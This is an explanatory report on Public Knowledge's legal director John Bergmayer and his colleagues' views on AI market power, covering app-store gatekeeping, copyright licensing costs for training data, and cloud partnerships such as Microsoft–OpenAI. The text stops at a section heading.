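# John Bergmayer and Public Knowledge on competition and market power in the AI industry

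## Who John Bergmayer is and what Public Knowledge argues about AI competition

John Bergmayer is Legal Director of Public Knowledge, a public-interest advocacy group in Washington. He specialises in telecommunications, media, internet and intellectual property law, and he argues the group's positions before courts and policymakers. He spent a summer at Public Knowledge as a law clerk before joining as a staff attorney in the year he finished law school at the University of Colorado. At first he worked on television set-top boxes and broadband policy.

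Public Knowledge works on broadband access, net neutrality, copyright reform, radio spectrum, platform regulation and, more recently, AI. Much of its competition work rests on the idea that a company controlling a gateway between businesses and their customers can favour its own services, so the law should set the terms on which others use the gateway. The group applied this idea first to broadband providers and then to internet platforms, before it took up AI. Harold Feld, a senior colleague of Bergmayer's, set out the general case in a 2019 book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*.

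### The app-store paper

Bergmayer worked out the idea in detail for one kind of gateway, phone app stores. In *Tending the Garden* (Bergmayer, 2020), he starts out quite sympathetic to Apple and Google. Before app stores, many ordinary PC users were too afraid of malware to install anything, and others installed whatever they came across. He thinks app stores have probably done more good than harm. But the review process that keeps malware off a phone can also keep off an app that threatens the phone's maker.

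Competition between Apple and Google doesn't solve this, partly because an iPhone owner who moves to Android has to buy a new phone and loses iMessage and a library of paid apps. But even if users could switch instantly, Bergmayer argues, developers "still have no choice but to meet users where they are." He therefore distinguishes dominance from market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing its customers. His test for dominance, taken from Feld, is the "cost of exclusion," or how much a business or a person would lose if the platform shut them out.

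Most of the paper describes specific Apple practices. In 2020, every web link on an iPhone opened in Apple's Safari browser by default, even if the owner preferred another browser. Apple reserved the phone's new ultra-wideband chip, which locates nearby objects, for its own apps, while it was rumoured to be about to sell item trackers that would compete with Tile. Apple had also made it harder for other companies' apps to track users' location in the background, for privacy reasons that Bergmayer accepts. But Apple kept collecting traffic data by default, even from people who navigated with Waze, and used it to improve Apple Maps. Apple's commission of about 30% also applied to things like ebooks and media subscriptions sold inside an app. Bergmayer calls this "taking a cut of someone else's business merely because it is possible."

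He also gives counterexamples. Game developers choose to sell through Steam, a store on the open PC platform, and pay it a 30% commission too, because users like the store. Google's Chrome overtook the browser that Microsoft ships with Windows, even though users had to install Chrome themselves. So neither a high commission nor a default setting proves by itself that a gatekeeper is abusing its position.

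His first rule is that users should be able to install software from outside the store ("sideloading"), provided a known developer has signed the code cryptographically. Several bodies should be able to issue the signing certificates (he suggests Mozilla as one), so that the platform is no longer the only authority. He is modest about what this would achieve: Android already allowed sideloading, and developers still needed to be in Google's store. Other rules deal with the platform's advantages one at a time:

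- The platform may require its own payment system only for app features that the developer could have sold in a single up-front purchase.
- Users can change every default, and the platform gives no preference to its own subscription services, such as music streaming or cloud storage.
- The platform does not use confidential data about other companies' apps to decide what to build next.
- When it adds a major new feature, it offers outside developers a secure way to use it.
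- It publishes the criteria by which its store ranks search results, and gives developers notice, reasons and an unbiased hearing when it rejects an app.

The duty to open new features is a rule about interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together and exchange data. In the maps case, Bergmayer would have Apple share its anonymised location data with other apps on the phone.

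None of this would stop Apple from improving its own product. Hundreds of developers sold flashlight apps before phones had a flashlight button, and Bergmayer sees no market there worth protecting. In 2019, Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign had proposed a stricter rule that would bar large companies from competing on marketplaces they run. Public Knowledge responded in a post that March with access rules much like those in the later paper.

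Bergmayer does not think antitrust law is the best tool for most of this, though he sees a strong prima facie case that some of Apple's and Google's conduct is unlawful. Antitrust cases tend to concern specific acts, and a private suit may change only one company's behaviour. Some of the harms he lists, such as censorship and the loss of old software, are not competition harms. He presents his rules as what a sector regulator might require. Such a regulator is a standing agency that can make rules for a whole industry, whereas antitrust enforcers act case by case. When Public Knowledge launched the paper, it said the aim was to limit platforms' ability to collect "rent", meaning to charge others for what the platforms own and control instead of for services they perform.

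He grants that the rules would require money, staff and time from the platforms, but judges the public benefit to be larger. He also says that he is not offering an economic theory of dominance. He could leave one out when writing about phones because hardly anyone doubted that Apple and Google were the two main platforms, but whether any company is dominant is a large part of the dispute over AI.

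### Who said what about AI

Bergmayer himself has produced little of Public Knowledge's work on AI competition. In *Sorry Sydney*, a March 2023 post for the group, he argues that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover the output of generative AI. He discusses competition only briefly. He concedes that a company like Microsoft can bear lawsuits more easily than a small firm can, and that a liability shield can therefore promote competition, but he still opposes one. He argues that restaurant chains can also better afford to defend a food-poisoning case, but that this is no reason to make it easier for small restaurants to poison people.

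In May 2023 Bergmayer addressed the US Copyright Office, a talk Public Knowledge lists as *Opening Remarks at the "Copyright and Artificial Intelligence" Listening Session*. A year later, *Section 230* (2024), a news article about AI and liability, quoted him. He worried that AI answers could put publishers and creators who depend on search traffic out of business, even though AI systems rely on them for credible information. He said that liability rules that gave search engines a reason to keep sending readers to other websites might be "a really good outcome." This is close to the complaint about app stores, since a search engine that answers questions itself competes with the sites that depend on it for visitors. But he was talking about liability, and extending his point to competition law is an inference. The remark appears to be his latest in public that bears on competition in AI,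 as no comparable statement from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced.

His colleagues have said more:

- Charlotte Slaiman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on Public Knowledge's behalf about the threat that big data poses to competition.
- Chris Lewis, the president and chief executive, gave Public Knowledge's testimony to a Judiciary subcommittee on restoring competition to digital markets. His appearance at a Senate forum on AI in November 2023 was about privacy and liability.
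- Elise Phillips, a policy counsel, spoke for Public Knowledge in January 2024, when it welcomed a federal inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.
- Nicholas García has written and spoken most directly about AI policy. García (2024), in *Putting the Public First*, presented a coalition's answer to the Senate's plans for AI legislation. In July 2025 he responded to the White House's AI Action Plan, and longform.social's *FCC Reviewing State AI Laws Under White House Plan* has his verdict: "a handout to already-entrenched, powerful tech companies." In his view the plan did far too little about access to training data, computing power and researchers.
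- Feld argued in 2025 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, has no power to override state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). That is a point about jurisdiction more than competition.

Public Knowledge has also taken positions as an organisation. In December 2023 it signed a coalition letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), that urged the Biden administration to act against anti-competitive behaviour in AI. Competition was a small part of its AI work at that stage. Its list of AI posts, filings and press appearances from January 2023 to March 2024 has 35 entries, and only three or four have titles that suggest a focus on market power. Copyright, disinformation and liability take up far more of the list.

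In its current position, published on its Trustworthy AI page, Public Knowledge calls monopoly power "a major hurdle for establishing trustworthy AI." It argues that if a handful of companies decide how AI is designed and used, the technology won't serve everyone. It wants to lower barriers to entry, the costs and obstacles that new competitors face in entering a market. It also supports open-source development, a new digital regulator, and "Public AI", meaning publicly funded and accountable compute, data and models as an alternative to corporate systems. It defends a right to train AI on publicly accessible data, which relies on fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

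Public Knowledge's *From AI to Antitrust*, from around October 2024, shows the connection to the app stores most clearly. The group argues that search engines are moving from indexing other people's content to producing their own, and that this will worsen the imbalance between them and everyone who depends on them. It asks for a new agency and laws against self-preferencing in search, which is roughly what Bergmayer wanted for phones.

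### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers, and Google is active at every stage. Chip designers such as Nvidia provide the processors, and cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out. The chips and data centres used for AI are called compute, and the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Developers use compute and data to train foundation models, which are large, costly to train, and adaptable by them or others to many products. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, sorts the data into four kinds: data a company collects from its own users and operations, data it licenses from others, data it gathers from the public web, and data that AI systems generate. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while others only sell access.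 Application companies build on the models, and people use the results through phones, browsers, search engines and office software.

The worry is that companies with market power at one stage can extend it to the next through foreclosure, which means shutting out rivals by denying them an input they need or a route to customers. *Tending the Garden* was mostly about routes to customers. In AI, inputs matter at least as much, and Radsch argues that the four kinds of data reinforce one another, which benefits companies that are already large. *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, a law review article, describes how dominant firms could use control of one layer to restrict interoperability in another, but it also counts open-source models, synthetic data and foreign entrants as forces working against that dominance.

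To answer questions about recent news, a chatbot has to search for information, a step known as grounding. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* points out that Google now has its own model to promote, so it has a reason to give rival chatbots worse search results, ration them, charge more for them or refuse to supply them. This is the same problem as in Bergmayer's examples of a private chip or private data feed. But Google has less control over search results than Apple has over the iPhone, because Brave and Bing also supply them, and the harm to a rival depends on how much worse their results are than Google's.

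### Act early or hold back

Public Knowledge is among those who want enforcers to act before the big platforms extend their power into AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* argues that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used acquisitions, bundling and self-preferencing to dominate their earlier markets and have ample opportunity to do it again. In January 2025 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that partnerships between big technology firms and AI developers can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. On similar reasoning, a court ordered Google to share search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. In *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks 52nd Annual Conference*, Slater credited the order with laying the ground for a more competitive AI industry. OpenAI, itself a large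 firm, also asked EU enforcers in September 2025 to prevent large platforms from locking in customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) reported.

Others see a young market in which companies still compete hard. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, objects that regulators are intervening before anyone can identify significant harm to competition. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that data protects AI incumbents as much as people fear, or that the winners of the last era can extend their dominance to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs" that keep overtaking one another. That is decent evidence of competition among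 models, but little evidence of competition among the cloud services they run on. The strongest objection to Public Knowledge's position comes from Andrew Ferguson, who as an FTC commissioner dissented from part of the agency's January 2025 report on AI partnerships. Ferguson shares the worry about Big Tech, but warned that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would entrench those companies further.

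## Whether paying to train on copyrighted work would protect the largest AI firms

Bergmayer said little about competition when he spoke to the US Copyright Office on 17 May 2023. *Opening Remarks by John Bergmayer* (2023) is mostly about who owns what AI tools produce. He had expected "low-quality regurgitations and remixes of existing work" but changed his mind after trying the tools. He says artists who make something interesting with them deserve copyright in it. The companies behind the tools, in his view, have no more claim to that work than Adobe has to a picture someone makes in Photoshop. He would keep the existing legal test for infringement, which is whether an output is "substantially similar" to a work in the training data. He thinks it would be a mistake to stretch copyright to cover general styles or to restrict uses that are now lawful.

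Bergmayer mentions platform competition once, in a list of problems that lawmakers have left unsolved, and he proposes an expert digital regulator to address the whole list. His colleagues, chiefly Nicholas García, argue that charging AI companies for training data would protect the biggest of them, but Bergmayer does not make that argument himself.

### The argument from cost

García's argument starts from the claim that training is already lawful. He made that claim to the Copyright Office with Meredith Filak Rose, another Public Knowledge lawyer. Judges in a fair use case weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, García and Rose (2023) rely on two cases that the copier won. In one, Google scanned whole books to build a search index that showed readers only snippets. In the other,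 Accolade, a games company, copied Sega's software to learn how to make games for Sega's console. García and Rose read the Sega case broadly, to mean that copying to learn is fair even if the copier ends up competing directly with the owner.

They also argue that a model doesn't contain the works it trained on. The image generator Stable Diffusion is a 4-gigabyte download, while the smallest version of its training set holds about 80,000 gigabytes of images. So the model can't have stored every image, but it could have stored some. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, points to the Copyright Office's finding that training can lead a model to memorise valuable content.

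In a submission to the White House, *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, García (2025) makes the economic argument that expensive licences would raise barriers to entry and drive small businesses and nonprofits out of AI development. This is because licences for training data are largely a fixed cost. A model needs roughly the same data whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a company with a billion users can spread the cost over far more people than a newcomer can. García thinks fear of copyright suits already has this effect, because "only the biggest (or most reckless) companies" can get the data they need.

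He expects large media companies to gain as well. If they can bargain over their archives, they have a reason to merge and build bigger ones. Writers and artists would then have even fewer buyers for their work, in industries where a few buyers already hold down pay. García and Rose say that copyright has never secured a living wage for most creators, and they prefer competition policy, labour law and a stronger safety net. Tori Noble likewise writes on the website Techdirt that music labels and publishers often fail to pass payments on to artists.

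The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also says that private licences will entrench the companies that arrived first with the most money. Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* reports that the US government made a similar argument in 2026, in a brief to the New York court hearing the copyright suits against OpenAI. The government warned that if courts required licences, the market would concentrate among companies able to absorb the cost. The administration therefore agrees with Public Knowledge on this point, even though García had called its AI Action Plan a handout to entrenched companies. But they agree about a prediction, and García gives no estimate of what the licences would cost.

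### What the deals show

Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a blog post from around September 2025, counts more than 100 confirmed deals by February of that year, covering every major AI developer and over 700 news brands. In deals with public prices, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. AI firms had committed about $3 billion to news publishers in all.

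A university lab or a small start-up could not pay such sums, but they are small for the largest developers. According to the same post, publishers hope for a licensing market of up to $30 billion within a decade, against an estimated $7 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure over that time. Even if AI firms paid $30 billion every year for ten years, the total would be about 4% of the infrastructure bill. For a company that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, the cost of compute is therefore a much larger obstacle than the cost of news articles, though licences for books, music and film would add to the licensing bill.

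Many smaller firms would never have to pay for licences, because they adapt an open-weight model that someone else has trained. Researchers have adapted Meta's Llama to find signs of cancer in tumours, for example. García's argument applies best to developers that train their own models on modest budgets, such as nonprofits, universities and start-ups.

Even for them, the damage depends on how owners charge. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents rightsholders, says that a licensing market for AI is already "robust and growing". Some of the schemes that Public Knowledge describes would charge small developers less:

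- Cloudflare, a network company, is testing a system that lets a website charge an AI firm each time it crawls a page. A small developer that needs as many pages as a large one would still pay as much.
- An advertising industry body, the IAB Tech Lab, prefers to charge according to how often a publisher's content turns up in answers to users. A start-up with few users would then owe little.
- Perplexity, an AI search company, pools subscription revenue linked to its browser and gives participating publishers 80% of it, so what it pays rises and falls with its sales.

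Charging by use or revenue removes most of the fixed cost, and with it much of García's objection. But it works better for chatbots that look up and cite articles than for training, where nobody can easily tell which of millions of works contributed to an answer. Finding the owners is also a problem. García and Rose call a system that requires prior consent "logistically and practically infeasible" at this scale. The Authors Alliance (2023) told the Copyright Office that licensing training data is neither desirable nor practicable, and objected to both collective and compulsory schemes. Public Knowledge has since softened a little, arguing in its post on publishers that so many large deals undermine the claim that licensing is too cumbersome to administer. Both views can be right, since a deal with News Corp takes one negotiation, while licensing the work of everyone who ever wrote a web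 page would take hundreds of millions.

### Whether data is a barrier at all

Some critics of early antitrust action, including ICLE, doubt that data does much to protect AI incumbents. If they are right, Public Knowledge may be worrying about the wrong thing. García and Rose themselves provide some evidence for this view when they say that academics and nonprofits assembled and published many of the most important training datasets. A newcomer who can download those datasets can get started without owning a search engine or a social network.

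On the other side, the News/Media Alliance quotes the Copyright Office's view that a model's performance "also depends heavily on the quality" of its data. AI firms would be unlikely to pay News Corp $250 million for something they could replace for free. But part of that price is probably for access to paywalled or new articles and for protection from lawsuits.

The claim that data is no barrier also depends on copyright law. Public datasets are cheap largely because their compilers don't pay for the copyrighted works in them. If they had to, data could become a barrier. ICLE's doubt that data is a barrier today is therefore compatible with García's prediction about a market where payment is compulsory. The two would conflict only if developers could build equally good models from material that is out of copyright or that its owners give away.

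### Google and the publishers

Another reply to García is that free use of content already favours one large firm, Google. By January 2025 more than 88% of leading US news outlets were blocking AI crawlers, according to Public Knowledge. Google is harder for them to block because it also sends them readers. Publishers complain that they cannot keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without risking their place in its search results. Penske, which publishes entertainment news, has sued Google over the summaries, citing lost traffic and "anticompetitive practices".

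In the Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google give publishers an easy way to refuse AI training without losing their place in search. He also declined to ban deals that give Google exclusive access to a publisher's content. Google can therefore keep collecting articles from any publisher that is afraid to block it, while a start-up must either respect publishers' blocks and go without the articles or ignore the blocks and risk a lawsuit.

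This is a weakness in the idea that free training keeps the market open. But a licence requirement alone would not fix it, since Google could ask for a free or cheap licence in return for a good place in search. Publishers need to be able to refuse the licence without losing their place in search, which is a matter for competition law. *Generative AI*, a law review article on fair use and unfair competition, notes that copying that copyright law excuses might still break competition law. Public Knowledge's position fits this reasoning, since it wants training to stay free and was disappointed that Mehta refused the opt-out.

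### Public Knowledge's middle way

Public Knowledge has looked for ways to bring news publishers money without legally requiring permission to train on their work. It suggests standard signals for how crawlers may use a site's content, cooperatives that let small publishers bargain together, and a law requiring every crawler to identify itself. It prefers that law to commercial blocking services, which close off more of the web and could become gatekeepers themselves.

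Its most developed idea is extended collective licensing, in which the government authorises an organisation to license every work of a certain kind, such as news articles, including works by owners who never joined. The organisation negotiates a price with AI firms and pays the owners, and any owner who dislikes the terms can leave and bargain alone. The government supervises the system but doesn't set the price, whereas under a compulsory licence it would. A small newspaper could collect money without hiring lawyers, and a small developer could deal with one seller instead of thousands. AI firms that took part would also be protected from lawsuits by publishers in the scheme.

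A single seller of all news would have market power of its own and could set a price that only large developers can afford. Public Knowledge accepts that this model has "significant hazards" and would turn to it only if voluntary deals stall. In *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, the group rejects much of the Office's legal reasoning but agrees that Congress should first wait for the courts and the market.

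It also wants any such system to exempt universities, libraries, nonprofits and genuinely open-source developers. The EU has tried something similar by letting research bodies train on works whose owners have opted out of commercial use, but many public-interest projects can't be sure they qualify, so they avoid using those works. If an exemption worked, it would answer the part of García's argument about nonprofits, but commercial start-ups would still have to pay.

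### What the courts have decided

Two rulings in June 2025 largely favored AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use "highly transformative" and had no evidence that it harmed the authors' market.

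The judges disagreed about what could count as harm. Under the theory of "market dilution", AI hurts authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copies anything. Alsup compared this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well, according to the Mass Law Blog. Chhabria took the theory seriously, but he refused to count the loss of training fees as harm, because that would assume authors had a right to those fees. The authors asked him in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

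Anthropic settled the rest of *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. The settlement concerned pirated copies and was not a training licence, so it does not show what training data costs or that only rich companies can afford it. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys books and scans them, as Anthropic also did, would not owe that money.

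The case closest to García's prediction involves ROSS Intelligence, which three University of Toronto students founded to build an AI search engine for court opinions and compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors attach to opinions, to frame the questions. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search on the same headnotes. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, holding that the use was not fair because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). That ruling is hard to reconcile with the lesson García and Rose took from the Sega case. Public Knowledge had joined a brief supporting ROSS, according to the Library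 Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025).

ROSS had gone out of business before the ruling. The case supports the idea that copyright can keep a small AI company away from a larger rival's data. Offering to pay might not have helped, since an owner has little reason to sell to a company that wants to replace it. But the winner was an established publisher, not one of the big AI labs. ROSS also had about ten million uncopyrighted opinions to work from, and might have paid lawyers to write its questions from scratch. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and ROSS's tool did not generate new text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees a wider threat to AI companies, but the ruling does not bind the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

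### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful missing fact is what small developers pay for licences. The public prices come mostly from the largest companies, which bought licences while the law was unsettled and may have paid partly to avoid lawsuits. García's argument is much weaker if publishers offer start-ups terms in proportion to their revenue, and much stronger if publishers refuse or sell exclusive rights to Google or OpenAI.

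To test how much AI models benefit from work that would require a paid licence, a researcher could train two models of the same size, one on everything available and one only on public-domain and freely licensed work, and compare them on the tasks that customers pay for. A small gap would mean developers could avoid most licence fees.

The ROSS ruling offers another test if other appeals courts go the opposite way or Congress steps in. The test is whether start-ups drop projects that rely on a competitor's copyrighted material and whether investors stop funding them. The question for creators is simpler to answer, because publishers and record labels know how much of their AI income they pass on to the people who wrote the articles and songs, and they could publish the figures.

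## Cloud computing, foundation models and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

Building frontier models requires spending far more on compute than on licences, and a few companies sell most of that compute. Several of Bergmayer's colleagues argue, in papers he did not sign, that these companies' control of compute will give them control of AI.

In July 2023 García and Rose, with their colleagues Lisa McPherson and Charlotte Slaiman, sent comments to the White House science office. They wrote that a new technology sometimes lets newcomers unseat the leaders, but that the big platforms had survived earlier shifts, such as the one to mobile phones. They worried that the same companies would use data and computing power "to pick winners and losers in AI". Their example was a cloud company that won't sell computing power to a possible competitor at any price unless the competitor gives it shares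 in return.

They also said that a start-up may not need a special relationship with a cloud company if it takes a free model and trains it further. This lets it skip pre-training, the first stage of building a model and one of the stages that use the most compute.

In the coalition letter that Tech Oversight published that December, Public Knowledge and ten other groups called big technology firms' minority stakes in AI developers "dangerous to competition", and named Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic. Elise Phillips, speaking for Public Knowledge, was more cautious when she welcomed the FTC's inquiry in January 2024. She said that incumbents' user data and their ownership of cloud infrastructure "raise questions" about whether the market was ready for healthy competition.

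By March 2025 García was treating the concentration as a fact, telling the White House that AI would "remain concentrated in the hands of a few dominant corporations" unless the government acted, mainly by building public compute. He compared AI to broadband, where in his account the government paid for the early research, private companies took over the network, and Americans ended up with slow, expensive service and little choice. But García gave no market shares and named no developer that a cloud company had turned away.

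### Why size lowers cost

Training a foundation model, like licensing its data, is largely a fixed cost, which is the economic reason to expect concentration. In an invented example, a company spends $1 billion to train a model that it will replace after a year, and $24 per user to run it for that year. With 10 million users, training costs $100 per user, for a total of $124. With 100 million users, training costs $10 per user and the total is $34. Even with an equally good model, the smaller company would have to charge more than three and a half times as much to break even.

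The advantage shrinks as companies grow. With a billion users the total is $25 per user, only $9 less than with 100 million. So costs like these favour a market with several large developers but don't by themselves lead to a monopoly. But if training the next model costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million users is back at $124 per user. Rising training costs can keep pushing out companies that were big enough a year earlier.

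A start-up can avoid most of the training cost by adapting an open-weight model, as García and Rose described, so its total is close to $24 at any size. But most of that $24 goes to compute, which the start-up probably rents from a cloud company.

### How a partnership can harm competition without a merger

The fullest public account of these deals is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, FTC staff did not name the companies behind most of the confidential terms, so few of those terms can be attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI.

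The developers promised to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which staff call "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Rival clouds can't compete for spending that a developer has already promised elsewhere. The investor also takes less risk, since it can resell the data centres or use them itself if the developer fails, as one of the cloud companies noted internally.

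Some contracts also limit where a developer can sell. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service until the model was on its partner's cloud, or offer its own customers a substantially better version. These terms protect the cloud company from being undercut by the developer it finances.

Depending on the deal, the cloud companies could also see their partners' model designs, training methods, customer numbers and revenue. One company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud companies build models themselves, so a developer may have less reason to invest in a discovery if its biggest competitor sees it early.

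A cloud company can also influence a developer without owning it. At least one cloud company got advance notice of important decisions, and one had the right to be consulted. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff say the cloud companies used their rights to different degrees, but don't show that any cloud company forced a developer to change course.

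In return, the developers got benefits including discounts and engineering help, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Staff listed three things to watch: whether other developers would lose access to compute and talent, whether partners would find it harder to switch clouds, and what the cloud companies would do with the information. Staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

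Ferguson, the FTC commissioner who warned against a knee-jerk response, voted to publish the report but objected to that list. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry, and told readers to treat the section "with tremendous skepticism". He is right that the list is speculative, but his objection doesn't apply to the contract terms, which he thought the public deserved to see.

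### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

The partnership is now on its fifth set of terms. The FTC's staff report covers the first two, Barnett describes the third, and announcements by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) cover the last two. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model.

| Date | Cloud | Microsoft's money and rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI makes Azure its exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
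| January 2023 | The companies reaffirm that Azure will run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion more |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may use other clouds, but must offer Microsoft the work first | Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal. OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and its API stays exclusive to Azure | Microsoft holds about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and keeps exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology |
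| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell everything on any cloud, though its products normally reach Azure first | Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |

Under the October 2025 terms, the exclusive rights would have lasted until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The later terms drop that condition for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which continue until 2030 up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) reports the rate as 20%. Barnett describes the payment as a share of profits, but Quartz and the companies call it a share of revenue, which OpenAI owes even in a year when it loses money. Microsoft also sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's, so OpenAI pays part of its revenue to a competitor.

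The looser terms suggest that OpenAI gained bargaining power as it grew. In February 2026, two months before Microsoft gave up exclusivity, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reports that OpenAI planned to buy large amounts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips, while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but didn't sue.

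OpenAI ended its dependence on Microsoft partly by making a similar deal with another hyperscaler, Amazon, that also combines an investment, a large purchase of compute and exclusive sales rights. The deal is good evidence that Microsoft could not lock OpenAI in, but weaker evidence that a developer can reach OpenAI's size without the hyperscalers.

The two companies still depend heavily on each other. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Even if all of that were cloud spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at that rate to spend the $250 billion it promised in October 2025, though it may well spend faster. An analysis of Microsoft's filings, reported in August by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*,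 attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI, so Microsoft would find it hard to mistreat OpenAI.

### What UK and EU authorities decided

Neither the UK nor the EU blocked the partnership. In June 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the EU's merger rules did not apply, though it kept asking about the exclusive terms. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership fell outside UK merger review.

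The UK and EU decisions were about jurisdiction, and both authorities asked who controlled OpenAI. A cloud commitment or a flow of confidential data can weaken competition even if OpenAI makes all its own decisions. No authority has found that the partnership causes harm, but neither the UK nor the EU examined the whole arrangement and cleared it.

### The case for the partnerships

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks these deals increase competition, contrary to what regulators believe. A developer needs billions of dollars before it has a working business. Venture capital funds may not take that much risk, and a company with little revenue can't easily sell shares to the public. Microsoft had the money and data centres that OpenAI's researchers needed. Without the partnership, Barnett argues, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup", and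 Google, which invented much of the underlying technology, would have had one fewer serious competitor.

He therefore asks critics to show how else an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly. If regulators make partnerships difficult, he thinks the big platforms will probably build the models in-house, because only they can afford to.

Barnett, like ICLE, doubts that the big platforms can carry their dominance into AI, and also disputes the idea that a monopolist gains by extending its power from one market to the next. According to a long line of antitrust scholarship, a company with a monopoly at one stage of a supply chain can already charge the full monopoly price there. If it also raises prices at the next stage, the total exceeds the most profitable level and the company loses customers. So when such a company expands into the next stage, the usual reason is efficiency.

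He accepts an exception for the foreclosure of rivals that are at least as efficient as the company itself. His example is Microsoft's treatment of Netscape in the 1990s, when Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape's browser away from users. But he sees nothing like that in its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft has no voting control, it has invested in competing developers such as Mistral, and OpenAI has bought computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Adding OpenAI's models to Word may hurt other software companies, but it gives users a better product, and Amazon could do the same with Anthropic's models.

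Barnett's account of the financing is persuasive, but he overstates how open the partnership was. Describing the facts as of the end of 2025, he writes that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft "is not exclusive". Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and that the OpenAI API would stay exclusive to Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says that exclusivity helped Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom.

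The end of exclusivity in April 2026 helps both sides of the argument. Microsoft and OpenAI kept working together afterward, so the partnership did not need exclusivity by then. But OpenAI was a far riskier investment in 2019, and Microsoft might not have invested its first billion dollars without exclusivity, though nobody outside the companies can say.

### Rivalry among models and concentration in cloud

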